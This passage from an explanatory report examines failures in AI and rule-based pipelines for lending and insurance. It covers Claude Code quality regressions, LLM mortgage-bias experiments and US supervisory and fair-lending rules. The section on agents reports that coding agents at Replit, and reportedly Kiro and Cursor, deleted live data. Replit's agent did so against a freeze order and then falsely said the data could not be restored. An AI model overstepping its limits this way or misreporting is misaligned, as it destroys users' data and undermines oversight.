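The routing fault began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A change on August 29 to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. At 0.8%, an evaluation of 200 requests would include fewer than two misrouted ones on average, and testers could easily take them for ordinary bad answers.

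Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline that users were reporting, according to snowan's summary of the company's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*. The company admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The user reports were also hard to interpret because symptoms differed between platforms. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the resolution to September 17, six weeks after the first fault. A bank using Sonnet 4 during those weeks could have validated the model in July and had no reason to test it again, since neither the model nor its name had changed.

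#### Three changes to Claude Code

The complaints of spring 2026 were about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic found no problem in its API, which lets developers use the same models with their own scaffolding. This is good evidence that the models' weights did not cause the problems.

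| Change | Dates in 2026 | What users noticed | What Anthropic's tests had found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Less intelligent answers | Slightly worse results with much shorter waits |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | No fault |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code | No decline before release, then a 3% drop on one broader evaluation |

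Anthropic's tests showed that the lower effort setting would reduce quality somewhat. Managers knew this and judged the time saved to be worth it, much as a lender chooses a cut-off. Users disagreed, and Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting. Most people kept the default, so the company's choice determined the balance of quality and speed they got.

The deletion of old reasoning was a programming mistake. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the input at each step includes the agent's reasons for its previous edits. To save money, the software was meant to clear old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared old reasoning again at every later turn, so the agent went on editing code with less and less record of its own reasons.

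This mistake got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, a condition that a quick test would never meet. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, one by hiding it in most sessions, and finding the cause took more than a week. End-to-end tests can therefore miss a fault in the scaffolding if they do not reproduce the conditions in which people use the product.

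The length limits were two sentences, one of which contained the instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". Anthropic tested them for several weeks and found no decline. It later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One of these showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Small declines in an agent's success rate are hard to detect. Suppose an agent completes 70% of tasks, and adding a sentence about length to its prompt lowers that to 67%. If testers run the old and new prompts on separate sets of tasks, they need about 3,700 tasks per set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same tasks for both prompts reduces the number, but few teams would run even a thousand tasks to check one such sentence.

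InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms match closely. She could do this analysis because the session files recorded each step, whereas an applicant rejected by a lender's agent has no such record.

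Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, release riskier changes gradually, and have more staff use the public version. These steps resemble a bank's approval of changes to its lending rules, and Anthropic took them without an order from a regulator. Its customers could also see the poor results and complain within days.

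### Agents with permission to delete live data

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent any changes and had instructed the agent not to proceed without human approval, according to Fortune (2025). Afterwards the agent's output stated that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

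The freeze was only an instruction in the prompt, with no hard-coded check to enforce it. Replit apps had also used a single database for both testing and live customer data, according to SaaStr, Lemkin's company. An agent that could change test data could therefore change live data. Lemkin discovered the deletion while using the product. A tester could have found the missing barrier earlier, without evaluating the model, by logging in with the agent's permissions and trying to delete a record.

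Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating test databases from live ones and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit's current documentation states that the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a copy. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly. If it deletes a column from the test database, publishing the app deletes that column from the live one too. The software flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

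The case of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, is less clear. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* reports that a tool customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) use to track their costs failed for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times, quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had chosen to "delete and re-create the environment".

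Amazon rejects this account and blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The failure affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and the company received no customer inquiries about it, but it still introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. According to The Decoder, a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that there had been at least two outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

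Both explanations of the December failure could be true. If the reported sequence is right, the access settings allowed the deletion and the agent's output triggered it. Neither account mentions testing Kiro with the permissions it had that day, which would have exposed the problem. Amazon's remedy puts a second person between the tool and the live system.

Replit's changes protected only Replit's customers. In the first half of 2026, an agent in Cursor, another company's coding tool, deleted a business's live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single command to a hosting provider, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by the customer, lifeof_jer. The customer blamed failures at two suppliers. The loss depended on both, because the agent could send the command and the hosting provider's system carried it out on the backups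 as well.

### Could a better model have prevented the harm?

Describing these incidents as scaffolding failures can understate the models' role. Replit's agent had clear instructions to stop and did not follow them, and a more reliable model might have asked Lemkin before changing the database. If the Financial Times is right about Kiro, a careful human engineer with the same access might have looked for a smaller repair than deleting the environment. Musk described Grok in July as "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds more like a weakness of the model than of upstream code. Another model given the same instructions might have refused to praise Hitler.

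The objection is weaker for the faults at Anthropic. A better model cannot use reasoning that software has deleted from its input or correct a compiler that interferes with its choice of words. Better models can still help by reviewing the scaffolding. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the faulty code change and the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

Where an agent has access to live data, permissions limit the harm even if the model is unreliable. Suppose each session carries a probability *p* of a destructive command. Over *n* independent sessions, the probability of at least one is:

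1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of issuing a command to delete live data in any session, the chance that it does so at least once in 50,000 independent sessions is over 99%. A model ten times as reliable reduces that to about 39%. If the agent has no permission to delete live data, the command fails every time, whichever model the company uses. But some agents are useful only because they can change live systems, and for them the model's reliability still matters a great deal.

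A change to either the model or the scaffolding can be enough to prevent an incident, so a company can truthfully name either as the cause. Investigators should treat the agent's own explanation with more caution than the company's. Replit's agent mentioned panic in its apology, but a language model generates an apology the same way it generates any other text, and the agent's claim about restoring the data had just proved false.

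### A prompt in place of a credit policy

A lender could also replace its rules and score with a prompt that asks a language model whether to approve a loan. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, using models that are now several generations old. They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and wrote six versions of each, varying only the applicant's stated race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). Income, debts, property value and all other details stayed the same.

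The researchers sent the 6,000 prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. For each one, the model had to return an approval decision (1 or 0) and an interest rate between 3% and 10%. The prompts contained no lending standards, such as a minimum score or a limit on debt, so whatever policy the model applied came from its training.

Bowen and colleagues estimated the effect of race with a regression. Its main result is roughly:

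Approval rate = *a* + 0.043 × *s* − 0.085 × *B*

Here *a* is a separate constant for each application, which accounts for everything its six versions share. The variable *s* is the credit score in standard deviations (61 points each) above the average, and *B* is 1 if the prompt describes the applicant as Black and 0 if white. Black applicants were 8.5 percentage points less likely to get a recommendation for approval. To make up the difference, they would have needed a score about 120 points higher, or (0.085 / 0.043) × 61. The model also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for them.

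The gaps were wider for people with weaker credit. At a credit score of 654, the gap was 13.3 points in approvals and 0.47 points in interest rates. On an average loan of $334,000, the rate gap would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years, according to the August 2025 version of *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*.

A bias audit based on the impact ratio might still have found no warning sign, because the ratio is 0.91 if the model approves 94% of white applicants and 85.5% of Black applicants. Comparing the model's decisions on versions of the same application is a much more sensitive test, because only race can explain a consistent difference.

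Bowen and colleagues then added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of the two questions. The 8.5-point gap in approvals, which amounts to 850 approvals for every 10,000 Black applicants, disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Anyone with access to the prompt could add or delete this sentence.

The experiment does not show how real lenders treat applicants. Bowen and colleagues do not expect lenders to use an off-the-shelf model in this way or to give it an applicant's race. They report that the model's approvals matched real lenders' decisions for 92.3% of applications, but lenders had approved 92% of the sample, so a rule that approved everyone would have matched about as often.

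In the later version, Bowen and colleagues found similar patterns across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Disparities also appeared when they signalled race only through the applicant's name or city. When they used real applications without the borrower's race, racial differences in the recommended interest rates disappeared once they accounted for credit risk. The size of the problem can therefore depend on which fields the scaffolding copies into the prompt. A customer-service agent may well need the customer's name, but an underwriting prompt can probably omit it.

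*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four small models with openly available weights on real mortgage applications, comparing versions of each application that placed the property in a mostly white or a mostly minority census tract, a small area used for statistics. Telling the models to avoid bias did not consistently reduce the disparities, and under some conditions it increased them. This may differ from the 2024 result because a model can more easily disregard a field labelled "race" than an address. The models also differ, so a lender that tests such an instruction on one model has to test it again before switching to another.

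*Hidden in the Reasons* also reports disparities in the models' explanations. When a model refused both versions of an application, it gave more reasons, and different ones, for refusing the version from the minority tract. The instruction to avoid bias also widened the gap in how often the models gave the reason "Other", which gives applicants nothing to correct or dispute. The disparity in reasons appeared even in a model with almost no gap in its decisions, so a lender that compared only approval rates would have missed it.

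## What bank supervision and fair-lending law cover

Two sets of US rules apply to the invented bank's loan decision. Supervisors examine how the bank manages its risks, including the risk of relying on a bad model. Fair-lending law forbids discrimination and requires the bank to give reasons for a refusal. Supervisors treat rules, scores and prompts differently from one another, but fair-lending law applies to the lender whichever layer produced the decision. Both sets of rules changed considerably in 2026.

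### Which layers count as models

SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017, was the main US guidance on models in banking until April 17, 2026. On that date, the three agencies replaced it with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now define a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and deterministic rule-based processes and software, provided that no such theory underlies their design or use. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

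The old definition of a model was broader. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it did not require a method to be complex, and it expressly included methods that relied on expert judgment if their output was a number. A scorecard with hand-picked weights, like Earnest's, would easily have qualified. It might still count today, because the new text mentions models that depend heavily on expert judgment, but a bank could argue that it doesn't, because adding up a few points is simple arithmetic.

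The table applies the new definition to the invented bank.

| Layer | Is it a model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and scaffolding that read the payslip | No | The footnote excludes generative AI, and the scaffolding is ordinary software |
| Rules on age, minimum income and loan size | No, if staff chose the limits by judgment | Fixed rules without a theory behind them |
| 40% limit on housing and debt payments | Probably not | Simple arithmetic, unless statistics underlie the limit or the estimate of card payments |
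| Score | Yes | A statistical estimate of the risk of default |
| Cut-offs and price table | Unclear | It depends on how managers chose the values |
| Underwriter's review | No | A person's judgment is not a quantitative method |
| Notice | No for a reason the underwriter picks, unclear for reasons that software calculates | Calculated reasons could count as part of the scoring model |

Cut-offs are the hardest case. Suppose the bank earns $1,500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $6,000 on one that defaults. If *p* is the probability of default, the bank breaks even when:

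1,500 × (1 − *p*) = 6,000 × *p*

This gives *p* = 20%. If managers set the hard cut-off at 500 because about 20% of borrowers with that score default, the cut-off is based on both statistics and economics. The software only compares two numbers, but the exclusion for deterministic rules might not apply, because it requires that no theory underlie a rule's design. However, a cut-off produces a yes or no, not a quantitative estimate, so it might not meet the definition of a model at all.

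If managers chose the soft cut-off of 660 because the underwriters have time for only 30 files a day, no theory is involved and the exclusion applies. Two numbers on the same settings page would then be treated differently. The bank could avoid this by examining both as part of how it uses the score, since the guidance covers the use of models as well as their design.

#### What the guidance asks about the other layers

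Someone who validates the score still has reasons to check its inputs and how the bank uses it. The Federal Reserve lists the quality of a model's inputs as a source of risk and warns that a sound model can be risky if a bank misuses it. A thorough validator might therefore trace the income figure back to the payslip and discover that a rule replaces blanks with zero.

The guidance also recommends assessing risk across the whole bank, including "interactions and dependencies among models". This would cover a fraud score that feeds into a default score. It less clearly covers an error that starts in a language model and passes through a business rule to a score, because only the score is a model under the definition. But the agencies also list other factors that could affect several models at once, such as shared data, so a careful bank could read the passage as covering such errors.

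A tool left out of the guidance is not exempt from control. Under the footnote on generative AI, the bank's own risk management should determine the controls for it. The OCC's separate expectations for automated underwriting apply to rules whether or not they are models. For example, approval criteria should match written policy and have an audit trail. But OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds one text written specifically for this kind of lending, the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, along with its appendix on safety and compliance issues.

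#### The British and Canadian definitions

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority takes a broader approach in SS1/23, a supervisory statement on model risk that took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model resembles the one in SR 11-7 but also covers non-numerical outputs. A decision rule may still fall outside that definition, but the regulator asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts of their model controls to complex rules that materially affect business decisions.

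Under Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect on May 1, 2027, a model can use judgmental assumptions as well as statistical techniques, and it only has to process data into a result. The definition expressly covers AI. Credit rules that encode experienced underwriters' judgment could therefore count as a model in Canada. In Britain they could need similar controls without counting as a model, and in the United States they would probably fall outside the model guidance.

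### How much force the guidance has

The agencies expect their guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with many or complex models may need it too. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. Sullivan & Cromwell note that SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year. The new guidance sets no schedule.

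Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice, but the OCC and the FDIC narrowed the second ground in a rule that took effect on November 2, 2026. According to Ncontracts' *September 2026 Regulatory Update* (2026), a practice is now unsafe or unsound only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudence and is likely to cause material harm to the bank's financial condition. Examiners can issue a formal criticism (a Matter Requiring Attention) only for a violation of banking law or for something that could reasonably be expected to become an unsafe or unsound practice.

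This test measures harm to the bank, which can be small even when many applicants suffer. Suppose a bank with an annual profit of $1 billion wrongly refuses 10,000 people a year because of a fault in the payslip step. If it would have earned $600 on each loan, it loses $6 million, or 0.6% of its profit, and an examiner would struggle to call that material. The examiner could mention the fault informally, but could not demand an action plan or track whether the bank had fixed it.

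The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap these limits on criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The rule does not apply to the Federal Reserve's examiners because the Fed did not join it.

#### Why banks welcomed the change and critics did not

The American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance, saying it makes room for responsible innovation. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, explains that SR 11-7 was written for statistical models that always give the same output for the same input, and that uncertainty about how to apply it to language models was slowing down careful projects. The narrower definition of a model also saves work, because a bank gains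 little from having an independent expert validate a minimum age of 18. The expert's time may be better spent on the score.

The same article accepts that the old framework did not suit generative AI, but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. When several agents work in sequence, one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input, and the new guidance does not assign responsibility for the combined result. This objection applies equally to the invented bank, where a misread payslip affects two rules and a score that belong to different teams.

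Others think examiners can manage without a new text. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to face the risks of generative AI. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, believes examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. General duties are enough when a bank takes them seriously, but they are harder to enforce against a bank that doesn't, because an examiner has no specific standard to cite and now must also show a likely and material financial harm.

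In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They had not done so by mid-June, according to the security company DefenseStorm (2026). The request would ask for comments and would not itself impose duties. Banks that want more detail in the meantime can use voluntary frameworks. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* describes one developed by a partnership between government and industry.

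### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54). The title is the name that a recent executive order gave to AI. The term covers the technologies that federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, as well as their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, and the uses it covers include credit decisions.

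The OCC suggests ranking each system's risk by what could happen if it fails, how much authority it has and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how advanced it is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The Replit incident fits this reasoning, since the agent could do serious damage only because it had access to a live database.

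Under this approach, a system's rank depends partly on its links with other systems, its effect on customers and whether the bank can reverse its decisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The invented bank's payslip reader would rank higher than its modest task suggests, because its errors can lead to refusals even though it doesn't approve applicants itself. An examiner who asks about the reader's links with other systems is more likely to find a faulty handoff than one who asks only whether the language model reads payslips accurately.

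The OCC also suggests that a bank document what each system is allowed to do and which data it can access, before launch and after a material change. The bank then has to decide which changes are material. The length of an edit is a poor guide, since one added sentence removed an 8.5-point racial gap in recommended approvals in the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues. A bank could instead treat every edit to a lending prompt as material until a test shows otherwise.

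Morrison Foerster reports that monitoring should cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. A step like the payslip reader could have excellent average accuracy even if it failed on every payslip from one employer.

Ordinary knockout rules, such as a line of code that refuses anyone earning less than $2,000 a month, may still fall outside the framework. The OCC's example shows that it recognizes rules can cause harm, but it relies on a legal definition of AI that refers to systems that use model inference to make predictions, recommendations or decisions. An income cutoff hardly fits that definition, so an examiner would have to review it as part of the bank's credit policy.

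The framework creates no new expectations for banks, and most of its suggestions are things a bank "may" or "could" do. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. That could help with hybrid pipelines, because a team that examines credit risk as a whole has a reason to look at the rules, the score and the prompt together. Schroeder (2026) reports in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks usually comply closely with such documents even though they are not legally binding. If a bank refuses, however, OCC examiners are subject to the November limits on formal criticism.

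### The state examiners' playbook

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the national organisation of state financial regulators, published its own framework on September 16, 2026, seven weeks before the OCC. It contains questions, lists of documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). It also covers generative AI, which the federal model guidance leaves out (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026).

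States supervise about 79% of US banks, but the OCC supervises most of the largest ones, so this figure does not measure the states' share of lending. For hybrid pipelines, it may matter more that the state framework also applies to state-licensed firms that are not banks, as CSBS (2026) announced. Many online lenders are such firms and have no federal bank examiner. The OCC and FDIC's new limits on criticism also do not apply to state examiners, even when they examine a bank jointly with the FDIC.

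According to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), a group of state attorneys general urged Congress in September to go further than the federal agencies that had left agentic AI out of their guidance.

### Discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, national origin, age and several other characteristics in any part of a credit transaction. The CFPB sets out the details in Regulation B. The law holds the lender responsible, so the invented bank could not defend a discriminatory refusal by saying that a vendor's model or a language model produced it. The lender therefore has a reason to check every layer.

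The strength of that incentive depends on which outcomes are illegal. Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, either openly or by deliberately using a proxy for it. Disparate impact, or the "effects test", covered neutral-looking practices with unequal results. A lender could defend such a practice by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

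The CFPB removed the effects test in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, and now holds that ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency had never taken this position in the nearly 50 years since the law took effect, and it adopted the rule as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

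The hypothetical lender's rules, score and document review had impact ratios of 0.85, 0.85 and 0.90, and a combined ratio of 0.65. Nobody at the lender intended to disadvantage group B. Members of that group could have challenged the practices behind the gap under the old rule, and the lender would have had to justify those practices. The CFPB's new reading leaves group members with no claim under ECOA, however large the gap.

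Investigators who look only for intent are more likely to find evidence in the layers people write, such as a knockout rule or a prompt, or in an underwriter's messages, than in a learned model. A model has no intent of its own, and its weights seldom reveal what its developers intended. Differences in approval rates can still raise suspicion, but an unexplained gap does not prove that anyone meant to cause it.

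#### Where disparate impact still counts

Other laws still allow claims of disparate impact, so a lender's exposure now depends on the type of loan and the state:

- The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other housing loans throughout the country, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it allows such claims. The US housing department has proposed removing disparate impact from its own fair housing rule, but it cannot overturn the Court's decision.
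- Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Ncontracts, it applies to lending and allows people to challenge scoring, automated underwriting and even groups of policies that work together.
- California, New York and New Jersey also recognise disparate impact, and the Massachusetts settlement with Earnest relied on it in part.

The Illinois law suits hybrid pipelines unusually well. A borrower who sues over a single policy may fail because that policy's impact ratio is 0.85. If the borrower can challenge the rules, the score and the document review as a group, the ratio is 0.65. The lender then has to show that the practice serves a legitimate purpose and that no less discriminatory alternative exists. To show this, the lender would need to know how the layers work together.

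The invented applicant wants a personal loan, so the Fair Housing Act would not help. In Illinois, the applicant could soon rely on state law. In a state without a similar law, a neutral rule with a discriminatory effect might have no legal consequences unless the courts reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA. Judges have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law since a Supreme Court decision in 2024. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading. A lawsuit against the CFPB's rule was active in early September.

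Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, because of the Fair Housing Act and state laws. A national lender may keep testing all its loans because using one test everywhere is simpler than testing only in some states. A lender that operates only in a state without such a law has less reason to do so.

None of these laws helps an applicant the pipeline refuses by mistake for a reason unrelated to a protected characteristic. For example, if software reads an unusual payslip as zero income, and such payslips are equally common in every group, the refusal is wrong but not discriminatory. The applicant's main protection is then the notice.

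### Reasons for a refusal

Lenders must still send adverse action notices and give specific reasons for a refusal after the 2026 changes to Regulation B. Telling applicants only that they failed to meet internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score is still not enough. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the new rule deals with disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

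The official commentary on Regulation B has instructions for pipelines with several layers, written long before language models:

1. If a factor leads to automatic denial, the lender must disclose that specific factor. A knockout rule therefore needs its own reason on the list.
2. If the score alone causes the refusal, the reasons must relate to factors that the model actually scored.
3. If the application passes the score and a person then refuses it, the reasons must relate to what that person considered.
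4. If the score falls in a grey band, where it leads to neither approval nor denial, and a person then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the review.

The invented applicant is an example of the last case, because the score of 648 was in the grey band between the two cut-offs. The letter gave only the underwriter's reason, the temporary job, when it should probably also have included the main factors that lowered the score, such as high card balances. The underwriter chose a true reason and the software inserted the right sentence, but nobody had designed the notice to combine reasons from two layers. Without knowing about those factors, the applicant might find a permanent job, apply again and fall into the same grey band.

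The CFPB applied these requirements to newer technology in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender may not choose the closest item from a sample form if the real reason is missing. Massachusetts later made a similar allegation about Earnest's drop-down menu. Circulars explain existing law, so the requirement to give accurate reasons does not depend on them.

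A notice can comply with Regulation B and still mislead the applicant. Its reasons must match the factors the lender considered, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If a rule records an unread payslip as zero income, the model scores an income of zero, and "insufficient income" accurately describes what the lender considered. An applicant who earns $4,000 a month could take it to mean that $4,000 is too little. If the lender also stated the income figure it had used, the error would be immediately apparent, but Regulation B does not require lenders to state that figure.

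## What insurance supervision covers

US states regulate insurance, and their regulators have recently added guidance on AI to much older laws about claims and prices. Three arrangements from the insurance cases show what the guidance and the older laws each cover: Cigna's matching rule, naviHealth's length-of-stay forecast with its staff targets, and the hand-set limits on price changes in Allstate's rejected plan.

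In the table, "clearly" means that the rules apply to the arrangement, whether or not the insurer has broken them. The table assumes that the insurer is subject to each regime. This may not hold in health insurance, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans and for health plans that employers fund themselves.

| Rules | Matching rule | Forecast used as a target | Hand-set price limit |
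|---|---|---|---|
| State guidance on AI | Arguable | Forecast clearly, target arguably | Price model clearly, limit arguably |
| Colorado's discrimination rules | Only with outside data | Only with outside data | Only with outside data |
| New York's 2024 letter | No | No | Arguable |
| EU supervisor's 2025 opinion | No | Forecast clearly, target arguably | Price model clearly, limit arguably |
| Medicare Advantage coverage rules | Clearly | Clearly if it decides coverage, arguably if it steers staff | No |
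| California's SB 1120 | Clearly, for medical necessity | Clearly if it decides coverage, arguably if it steers staff | No |
| General law on claims and prices | Clearly | Clearly | Clearly |

### The NAIC bulletin

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of state insurance regulators, writes model texts for states to adopt but cannot make law itself. It approved a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. According to Mills (2026), in *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*, 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted the bulletin by early 2026.

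The bulletin relies on existing laws against unfair trade practices and unfair claims settlement. Under it, regulators expect every insurer to have a written, risk-based programme for AI systems that make or support regulated decisions (Mondaq, 2023). But it only encourages insurers to test for errors, bias and potential unfair discrimination, according to Sullivan & Cromwell.

Whether a matching rule belongs in the written programme depends on the bulletin's definitions, reproduced in Wisconsin's version, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (Wisconsin OCI, 2025). An "algorithm" includes "a set of rules that, if followed, will give a prescribed result", which describes Cigna's rule exactly. But the programme is for "AI systems", defined as machine-based systems whose outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, influence decisions. Software that marks a claim for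 denial arguably makes a recommendation, though an insurer could reply that looking up two codes in a list is not artificial intelligence in any ordinary sense. The NAIC's earlier surveys of car and home insurers would have supported that reply, because they distinguished machine learning from an algorithm that follows set rules (Carrier Management, 2024).

The definition of "adverse consumer outcome" also limits which harms count, because it covers only decisions that both hurt the consumer and violate an insurance standard. A medically wrong but lawful refusal would not qualify, so an insurer has to know what the older law forbids before it can assess this risk.

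### The questionnaire and its pilot

To help examiners find out what insurers actually do, the NAIC wrote a questionnaire, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. The September 2026 draft, the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, has four optional parts:

- Exhibit A counts AI systems and AI models in each area of the business, including claims and prior authorization, and requests an inventory of models.
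- Exhibit B is about governance, including the board's role, vendors, complaints and validation.
- Exhibit C requests details of high-risk models, such as their limitations, how the insurer tested them and when it last did so.
- Exhibit D lists 24 kinds of data, from driving behaviour to voice analysis, and asks where the insurer gets each one.

The draft defines an AI model as something that learns from data. An insurer with a matching rule might therefore add one to its count of AI systems but then leave the rule out of the inventory and Exhibits C and D. A hand-set price limit could be omitted in the same way, although the price model it applies to would be listed.

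A length-of-stay forecast would be in the inventory, but no question mentions staff targets. The closest ones cover whether a person is involved, how the insurer finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. Exhibit D also includes a question about how the insurer uses a model's output. An examiner could then discover a 1% target by asking to see how the insurer judges its case managers' performance.

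According to minutes published by the NAIC (2025), the American Council of Life Insurers wanted the questionnaire to exclude algorithms that do not make decisions autonomously. Regulators refused because such systems still influence decisions. An insurer therefore can't leave a forecast out of its answers merely by calling it an estimate for staff.

Insurers still have a lot of control over what they report. They set the criteria for "high-risk", and either the regulator or the insurer chooses a materiality threshold for Exhibit A. The draft defines materiality as the dollar amount that would change an examiner's view of the insurer's finances. Cigna expected its rule for one nervous-system test to save about $2.4 million a year, less than half of a hypothetical $5 million threshold, while producing more than 17,800 denials. Exhibit A has separate columns for models that affect consumers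 directly, so a small financial effect should not hide a large effect on patients. To make sure, a regulator could set a second threshold based on the number of people affected.

#### What the pilot produced

Twelve states began trying the questionnaire in March 2026, according to the NAIC (2026). Some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others used it as a stand-alone inquiry. The NAIC planned for regulators to consider a final version at their autumn meeting.

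The pilot's public results so far are changes to the form. The summary of changes in the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* calls the explicit request for a model inventory the most notable addition to Exhibit A. The form also now counts generalized linear models separately. These formulas combine factors such as age and location into a price or a prediction. Insurers use them widely for pricing, but an earlier draft of the form left them out. The insurers' answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell from the pilot how many harmful rules or targets examiners found, if any.

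Insurers and consumer advocates both dislike the NAIC's approach, for opposite reasons. Eight trade groups (ACLI, AHIP, APCIA, BCBSA, CAI, IRI, NAMIC and RAA) wrote a letter asking for another draft to comment on before any state started the pilot. Advocates called the NAIC's work on AI "devoid of any guidance", according to *Switching Sides* (Hilton, 2025). California, one of the pilot states, may go further on its own. It is surveying insurers about their use of AI and will hold a workshop on December 15 that covers human oversight and responsibility for vendors' technology, among other subjects, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

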